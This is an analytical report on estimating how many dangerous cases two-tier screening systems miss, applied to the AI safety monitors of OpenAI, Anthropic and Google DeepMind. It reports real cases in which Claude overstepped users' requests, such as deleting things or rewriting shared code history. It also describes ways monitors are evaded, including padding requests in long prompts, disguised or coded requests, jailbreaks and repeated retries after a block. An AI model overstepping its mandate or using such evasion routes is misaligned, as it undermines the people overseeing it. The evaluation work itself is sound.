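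Sze sometimes brought in more than $1 million in cash in a day, without needing to split his deposits. He used accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards. TD Bank filed the cash reports that the law required, but more than 500 of them, covering over $400 million, did not name him as the person making the transaction.

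## How can misses among cleared cases be counted?

Below-the-line tests and random tax audits both find misses by checking cases that the first stage cleared. To calculate a miss rate from these findings, an operator has to know how the checked cases were chosen.

### Correcting for verification bias

If doctors check only the people whom a test flags, verification bias makes its sensitivity look like 100%. Usually they also check a few of the people it clears, which makes the error smaller but harder to notice. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of an imaginary cancer screening programme. Three-quarters of the people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with a normal scan do:

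| | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 116.7 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

The last column applies a widely used correction by the researchers Begg and Greenes. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, they use the share of checked people who have the disease to estimate how many unchecked people have it:

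estimated cancers in a group = people in the group × cancers found ÷ people who had a biopsy

The corrected sensitivity is 66.7 ÷ 116.7, or 57%. The scan therefore misses about 43% of cancers, compared with an estimate of about 9% based on the biopsies alone.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are typical of those who were not. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this assumption fails when doctors also use other information to decide whom to check. Suppose doctors checked 40 of the 400 people with normal scans because those 40 had worrying symptoms, and only 2% of the other 360 had cancer. The scan would then have missed about 12 cancers instead of 50, and its true sensitivity would be about 85%.

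The result also depends heavily on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a self-collected HPV test, where a single missed case would have cut the reported corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%. They suggest planning in advance to check a random sample of the people with negative results, which makes the assumption true by design.

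### How many clean reviews are enough?

Suppose a share p of cleared cases is dangerous, and reviewers check n of them at random. The chance that they find nothing dangerous is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in samples of more than 30 patients.

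In the earlier million-case example, the first stage caught 90 dangerous cases and missed 10 among the 950,000 it cleared, or one in 95,000. The table shows what a clean random sample of the cleared cases would establish:

| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the dangerous share | Misses that could remain | First-stage sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 1% |
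| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49% |
| 285,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 10 | 90% |

Supporting a bound of one in 95,000 takes 285,000 clean reviews, nearly six times as many cases as the system sends to deep review. (The rule assumes an infinite pool. For a single pool of 950,000, about 246,000 clean reviews would be enough.) A sample of 285,000 is unlikely to be clean unless the first stage is better than the one in the example. If the pool contained 10 dangerous cases, the sample would include three on average and be clean only about 3% of the time. A single miss in the sample raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

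Tests of AI models have the same difficulty. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 sampled outputs from a model typically contain no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, so two models with no sampled failures could have very different rates.

Estimating sensitivity takes even more work. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows that, with plain random sampling, the number of labelled cases needed is inversely proportional to prevalence. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, an operator needs about 138 dangerous cases. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, finding that many would take about 1.4 million random reviews.

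A small upper bound on failures across all cases can also leave the failure rate among dangerous cases very uncertain. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing how the software had rated them, and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the paper puts the upper bound on failures at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But six successes out of six are compatible with failure in up to 46% of the conversations where someone was at risk.

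### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they look where misses are most likely, usually just below the threshold. Their sample then no longer resembles the whole pool, so they have to weight each case by the number of cases it represents. If they review one in 180 of the cases in some range of scores, each dangerous case they find there counts as 180.

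Suppose reviewers have time for 30,000 of the 950,000 cleared cases and spend most of it just below the threshold. The last two columns give two ways in which the 10 misses might be distributed:

| Score | Cleared cases | Reviewed | Each counts as | Misses, if most score near the threshold | Misses, if most score very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
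| Lower | 900,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 2 | 8 |

If most misses score near the threshold, reviewers will find about four of them and estimate a total of eight, which is close to the true number. A plain random sample would need 380,000 reviews to find four.

If most misses score very low, reviewers will typically find one miss and estimate a total of two. They have a 96% chance of seeing none of the eight low-scoring misses, and if they do see one, their estimate rises by 180. The estimates are correct on average over many audits, but nearly every audit's estimate is far too low. The rule of three shows this risk, because finding no misses in 5,000 reviews is still consistent with up to 540 misses among the 900,000 low-scoring cases.

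Poor scores do not bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the method's validity comes from random sampling within each range of scores and from the weights, so the scores only divide up the cases. They do make the estimate less precise when they are poor, and the loss of precision can be severe when misses are rare.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. For the same number of reviews, using the scores raised the share of violations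 in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

In their simulation, weighting the sampling by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Weighting it by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights in the estimate.

The most efficient sample depends on the quantity the audit is meant to estimate. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that researchers use the model's own scores instead, which assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Liskowski (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, notes that cheap models' scores are often inaccurate as probabilities, which makes sampling weights based on them less efficient. The assumption would fail badly for a new kind of attack that the first stage scores near zero. Including some uniformly random cases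 in the sample protects against this only if there are enough of them to include a rare miss.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. A large company may have millions of documents to search, so its lawyers use keywords or trained software to decide which to read. The documents the search leaves out are called the null set. An elusion test takes a random sample of the null set and measures the share that is relevant. That share, called elusion, is 100% minus the negative predictive value.

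Courts have required such tests. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of the drug Acthar, the two sides had agreed to search documents by keyword, but the manufacturer objected to checking the documents the search left out. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found it reasonable and proportionate to check a random sample of them. The manufacturer had complained about the cost but had given no evidence of it.

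The plaintiffs in that case proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. This takes 2,399 documents, a number that has become "an odd fixation" in the field, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021).

The 2% margin applies to elusion, and the uncertainty about sensitivity can be much larger. Suppose a search finds 10,000 relevant documents and leaves 900,000 in the null set. If 24 of 2,399 documents sampled from that set are relevant, elusion is 1%. This implies about 9,000 missed documents, so the search found only about 53% of the relevant ones. Allowing for chance, the figure could be from about 43% to 62%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, therefore argue that samples of this size can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

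A more thorough test also checks the documents that lawyers have read. Grossman helped oversee one as special master in an antitrust case about chickens, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018). Where the parties used software to select documents, the court's protocol called for three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had marked as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had marked as irrelevant
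- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

An expert then judged all 3,000 documents mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. Scaling up the results from each sample gave an estimate of the combined sensitivity of the software and human reviewers. Under the protocol, 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but it also mattered whether the missed documents contained anything new or important. The test did not cover documents that keyword filtering had removed before the review began.

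Blind judging matters because reviewers who know that the software rejected a document may be inclined to agree with the rejection. Grossman and Cormack say that without blind judging, nobody can put a limit on the error.

Testing repeatedly until the result is good enough also biases the estimate. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) analyse reviews that stop as soon as the sample suggests they have reached their target. In a simple case where the target is to find 50% of the relevant documents and the sample contains 10 of them, such a review finds only about 45% on average. An operator who keeps lowering a first-stage threshold and retesting it on the same sample until it passes will overestimate the first stage's sensitivity in the same way.

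### Planting known cases

Real bombs in airport baggage are too rare to show how many an officer would miss. Many airports therefore use threat-image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records the answer. Officers who miss too many of these inserted images may have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

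Planted cases are useful mainly because the operator knows the right answer in advance. If a first stage catches all of 300 planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate on cases of that kind below 1% with 95% confidence, however rare they are in real traffic. Planted cases can also test whether a case reaches the first stage at all. At TD Bank, a suspicious test payment sent as a domestic ACH transfer would have produced no alert, which would have exposed the gap in monitoring.

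The hit rate applies to real threats only if the planted ones resemble them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images from one European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in trays and 8% of images of bags. Officers may catch some planted threats because they look odd, in which case the hit rate would overstate how often officers catch real ones.

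AI developers plant cases through red-teaming, in which testers write dangerous requests or try to trick a model into misbehaving. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that success rates on a fixed set of attacks do not estimate how often violations occur among all users. Such an estimate would require knowing what share of users are attackers and which attacks they use. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of the attacks in its test set but 60% of a newer kind. If real attacks are split evenly between the two kinds, the monitor misses 31% of them.

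Users also express themselves in ways that testers do not think of. One person in the study by Stamatis and colleagues had explained to Ash a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency. The safety classifier did not react when the person later used only the code. By contrast, nearly every model in the study scored almost perfectly on two of the four published test sets.

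A developer can use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps misses below a set rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes such a method. Its authors knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a maximum miss rate. Such a guarantee covers only traffic similar to the labelled examples.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some misses, such as interval cancers and disputed card payments, come to light without extra reviews. This happens only if the harm becomes visible and someone connects it to the cleared case.

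User reports are a weak substitute. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that some people don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a crime has even less reason to report the conversation.

### Running deep review silently

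An operator can also run deep review on a random share of all traffic, including cleared cases, and use the results only for measurement. Pinterest does this with a daily sample. A language model labels the sampled items, and Pinterest takes no action against content or users based on those labels. The measurements therefore stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds.

In the million-case example, silently reviewing 1% of cleared cases would add 9,500 deep reviews to the existing 50,000. The sample would include only one missed dangerous case for every ten million cases screened. A system that screens a million cases a day would find one about every ten days, so a useful estimate would take months.

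Stamatis and colleagues used a similar method on 20,000 random conversations with Ash. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a real risk in 80. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800, a figure that assumes all 456 it caught were real. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed.

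### When deep review is wrong

Deep review also makes mistakes, and among cleared cases its false alarms can far outnumber the real misses. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, running it on all 950,000 cleared cases would produce about 9,500 false alarms and find at most 10 real misses.

Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, that removes the expected false alarms:

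true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This works when dangerous cases are common enough. Here they are too rare, so the false-alarm rate would have to be known extremely accurately. If it were 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would change by about 100 cases, ten times the true number of misses. Experts therefore have to examine the flagged cases individually, as the clinicians did for Ash.

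Expert confirmation removes false alarms but does not find the misses that deep review overlooks. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, deep review would find only 4 of the 10 misses, so an audit based on it would estimate first-stage sensitivity at about 96% when the true figure is 90%.

To find out how much deep review misses, experts need to judge a random sample without seeing the deep review's results. Dobi and colleagues draw this sample from the same daily selection as their main estimate, because a test set chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates. In the Ash study, the language model flagged all six at-risk conversations that clinicians found among the 600 conversations, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

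Experts also disagree. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert read an entire document collection and another graded the work, the first would appear to find about 65% of the relevant documents. Some apparent misses are therefore differences of opinion, which clearer definitions would reduce more than a better first stage would.

### What each method can detect

| Method | Misses with very low scores | Misses that deep review would also make | Cases that never reach the first stage | Main weakness |
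|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begg and Greenes correction | Yes, if the checked cases are typical | Yes, if the check is better than deep review | No | One or two misses can change the result greatly |
| Random expert review, including elusion tests | Yes, with a large enough sample | Yes, if experts recognise them | Only if the sample includes them | Rare misses require a huge number of reviews |
| Expert review weighted towards the threshold | Rarely | Yes, if experts recognise them | Only if the sample includes them | A clean result says little about low scores |
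| Planted cases | Yes, for the planted kind | Yes, because the answer is known | Yes, if planted before the point of exclusion | Reveals nothing about kinds that nobody planted |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden or unreported harm stays uncounted |
| Silent deep review | Yes, with a large enough sample | No | Only if the sample includes them | Experts must separate misses from false alarms |

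## How do two-tier monitors for AI systems work, and what do they miss?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their two-tier monitors mainly on known dangerous cases, much as airports test baggage officers with planted images. Some of the published results show which stage missed a case, while others are given only for the two stages combined.

The first stages also differ in what they detect. OpenAI's first stage checks for a sensitive subject, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes check for signs of danger. A separate monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluates the actions an AI agent is about to take.

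### OpenAI: topic first, danger second

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks only whether a text is about cybersecurity. If it is, the system sends it to a safety reasoner, a specially trained language model that matches the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. By September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI was using the same design for biology and chemistry too.

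A topic is easier to recognise than a danger. Two people can ask the same question about growing a virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other a weapon. The vocabulary usually makes clear that the topic is biology, but the danger depends on the person's purpose, how much practical detail the answer gives and what came earlier in the conversation. Test data for topics is also easier to produce. When OpenAI evaluated its 2025 monitor, it used synthetic labels for the topic, but biology experts labelled every example in the danger test by hand.

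The drawback is that the first stage also escalates harmless biology, so OpenAI has to run deep review on homework questions about cells.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate figures for the two stages of an early version, which covered biology. In February 2026, OpenAI published similar figures for the cybersecurity monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model:

| | Biology, July 2025 | Cybersecurity, February 2026 |
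|---|---|---|
| Share of on-topic content that the topic classifier flags | 96.0% | over 90% |
| Share of the topic classifier's flags that are on topic | 73.7% | – |
| Share of dangerous content that the safety reasoner flags | 83.8% | 77.8% of prompts, 88.8% of answers |
| Share of the safety reasoner's flags that are correct | 64.7% | 37.1% for prompts, 24.1% for answers |

The system's sensitivity to dangerous requests can't be found by multiplying 96.0% by 83.8%, which gives about 80%, because the 96.0% is the share of all biology content that the classifier recognises, and dangerous requests may be a tiny part of that. Suppose 100 of 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous. The classifier would miss 4,000 conversations, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none. Dangerous requests might be easier than average to recognise as biology because they are technical, or harder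 because people disguise them.

The safety reasoner's figures come from a deliberately hard test, which included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The reasoner probably does better on ordinary dangerous requests.

For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI reported the sensitivity of the two stages together. The last row of this table shows what the overall figure would be if errors on prompts and answers were independent:

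| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall, if errors were independent | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, presumably because the monitor has two chances to catch each conversation. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers catches less than one percentage point more than checking answers alone. About 19 in 100 dangerous cybersecurity conversations get past both checks, but only about 5 would if the two checks' errors were independent. When the monitor misses a dangerous prompt, it usually misses the answer too. The figures do not show whether the topic classifier or the safety reasoner causes these misses.

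GPT-5.6 also introduced a broader first stage. On its two larger models, new topic classifiers that read the model's internal activations run alongside an updated version of the older classifier. The system escalates a text if any of these classifiers flags it, so the parallel rule applies within the first stage.

A user who sends several dangerous prompts gives the monitor more chances to catch one. OpenAI tracks flags by account and can restrict or ban users who accumulate them. If the safety reasoner caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and its errors were independent, it would have about a 1% chance of missing all three prompts from someone who sent three. But an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses can reuse it, so the real chance may be much higher.

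### Anthropic: a probe and a combined score

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the current version, the first stage is a probe that reads the activations, the numbers that Claude computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

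probe score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger an escalation.

Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

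When the averaged score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which reads the prompt and answer together. The final decision uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have passed it. If the probe gives 0.5 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is about −0.63 and the exchange goes through.

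Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. But the system combines the scores only for escalated exchanges, so this cannot catch dangerous exchanges that the probe has already cleared.

An earlier version used two classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second and using about a third of the compute. About 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier for deep review. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes about 0.33 and deep review 0.10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute therefore saved far more than a more efficient deep review could have.

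| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share escalated | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier on everything | 150% | – | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as running one classifier on everything. It would escalate about 55,000 of every million exchanges and refuse about 500. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute and an 87% fall in refusals from the original system's 0.38%. The fall is smaller when measured against the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison, which refused 0.073%.

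It is harder to tell how many dangerous exchanges the first stage misses. For the version with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to flag the "vast majority" of examples from internal attack tests. If that means 95%, the system would miss 5 in every 100 similar cases even if the deep review were perfect. If it means 99.9%, the first stage barely limits how many the system can catch.

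They also tested a probe on its own against about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the threshold was high enough to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic has a much lower threshold and should miss fewer of these attacks, though new attacks may be harder to detect.

In live testing of the full system, paid testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the version with two classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the new system is harder to beat. These counts cannot be converted into a miss rate because they count successful strategies, not missed exchanges.

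### Google DeepMind: two thresholds

Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run on Gemini. The system they tested clears requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends those in between to a larger language model. The larger model can therefore correct both the probe's false alarms and its misses, but only for requests with in-between scores.

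*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that running a probe first and sending about 8% of cases to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error than using either model alone. The probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone had 2.04%, on a weighted score that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case.

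The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so it is uncertain which setting is best. The researchers also identified the best setting from the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new data.

The combination could work well because the two models miss different attacks. These are their miss rates when each works alone:

| Kind of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
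|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another AI model disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(The table leaves out very long inputs, on which some probe designs failed badly.)

Flash can catch some of the disguised requests that the probe would miss, provided they score above the lower threshold. But escalating more cases does not always help. Beyond the best setting, the error rose again, presumably because Flash was overruling correct decisions by the probe.

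### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent in which Claude edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked users to approve most actions, and they approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a two-tier monitor makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the monitor's error rates by stage, so readers can work out which stage lets dangerous actions through.

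An action can pass through up to four steps:

1. Allow rules clear actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with any that the user's own settings permit.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which records changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
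4. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Allow rules come before the first stage, so the classifier cannot catch a dangerous action that they clear. TD Bank had the same problem with payments it never monitored. Auto mode therefore suspends any user rule known to let the agent run any code, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete. This precaution matters because users often write broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026.

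Unchecked file edits leave a smaller gap. If the agent writes a harmful script and then tries to run it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, but it doesn't do so if the user runs the script later.

### Where auto mode loses dangerous actions

Anthropic tested the monitor on two sets of dangerous actions. One contained 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for, such as deleting something it judged to be in the way. The other contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Subtracting the first stage's misses from the total gives the number that deep review missed:

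| | Real overreaching actions | Synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first stage | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Missed by deep review | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| System miss rate | 17% | 5.7% |
| Deep review's miss rate on the actions it received | 11% | 4% |

In both sets, deep review missed more dangerous actions than the first stage did. The system would still miss 6.6% of the real actions if deep review were perfect, compared with about 11% if the first stage were perfect and deep review did equally well on the extra cases it received. Improving deep review could therefore prevent more misses here.

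Deep review is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and deep review cut this to 0.4%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about 9.3 of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. Adding deep review would reduce the wrongly blocked actions to about 40, but the system would catch only 8.3 of the dangerous ones.

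The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only 9 of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

The split of misses between the stages is even less certain. No whole number of actions out of 52 comes to 6.6%, so the figure may be an average over several runs. It implies that the first stage missed three or four actions and deep review five or six, which is too few to establish which stage is weaker. The synthetic leaks are better evidence because they include more misses, 18 by the first stage and 39 by deep review.

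The 52 actions may also make the monitor look better than it is. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set. That stage would probably miss more than 6.6% of new cases.

### Why auto mode approves dangerous actions

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tries to overwrite the code's shared history, and the classifier treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

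Both stages use the same model and nearly the same instructions, so they are likely to share this blind spot. If Anthropic silently ran deep review on actions that the first stage had cleared, the review would probably approve many of the same mistakes. Having humans review those actions, or planting actions that the user had clearly not authorised, would be a better test.

In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent, or a malicious web page, from persuading the classifier to approve an action. But if the agent cancels a computing job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked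 things that users had plainly requested.

After a block, the agent can try another approach. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Letting the agent retry makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts at a dangerous action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to produce similar results for similar attempts.

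### The August 2026 red-team test

Before making auto mode the default for individual and team plans, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test it for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

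Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks in this group that it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If auto mode had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks before the update, it would now miss about 8% of them, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

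The fall from 12% to 7% was measured on attacks that Apollo designed to defeat the classifier. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real overreaching actions by an agent that was trying to help, so the fall doesn't show that this rate has also dropped to 7%. In a separate study of human approvers, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of these error rates come from test cases that the developers collected themselves. Outside testers have mainly looked for ways to get past the monitors. Such tests can prove that a weakness exists, but they can't measure how often dangerous cases get through.

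The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to the safety reasoner's chain of thought and exact policy when it tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that in every round of testing before launch, the institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often finding them within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.5, the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness.

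SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models on its own set of requests. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%. OpenAI's own tests had put the sensitivity of GPT-5.6's biology monitor at 94.8%. The figures are not directly comparable, because SecureBio also counted refusals by the model itself and may have drawn the line between safe and dangerous requests differently, but they do show how much a result can depend on who chooses the test cases.

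A perfect score in an outside test can also be weak evidence of how well the monitor works. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) ten times each on several Claude models. None succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the monitor.

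## Why can a first stage miss more in use than in tests?

A miss rate describes only the cases in the test that produced it. A first stage can miss more in use for three reasons: real inputs may differ from test inputs, the first stage may fail on the same requests as the model it protects, and people it blocks can try again.

### Changed inputs

A monitor can work on short messages and fail almost completely on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the simplest probe missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests. It missed 99.1% of the attack requests that the researchers hid in prompts of up to about a million tokens, filled mostly with computer code.

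The probe fails because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose a dangerous request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, ordinary code scores −1 per token, and the threshold is zero. On its own, the request scores 4. Adding 200 tokens of code lowers the average to zero, and adding a million lowers it to about −0.9998. Harmless code alone scores −1, so no practical threshold could separate it from code containing the request.

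The researchers redesigned the probe to look for the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt. The version they selected averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere has little effect. The table compares several designs:

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
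|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens caught nearly every long attack but produced more false alarms, presumably because a million tokens offer many chances for one to look suspicious.

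Using a language model as the monitor does not guarantee better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones.

If one in five real attacks were long, the simplest probe would miss about 31% of all attacks, compared with 14% in a test on short prompts. The redesign mainly fixed the length problem, and the selected probe was still weak on the gradually malicious conversations and disguised requests described earlier.

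Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found a similar drop with images. They studied requests whose safety depends on a photograph. For example, asking how to serve a dish is dangerous if the photograph shows spoiled food. On one set of test cases, a probe caught 88.0% of dangerous cases when many of the test photographs had also appeared in its training data, but only 29.9% when all the test photographs were new.

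The first figure was high because each photograph in that set had the same label every time it appeared, so a probe could score well by recognising the photograph. Even a lookup table of file sizes always gave the right label.

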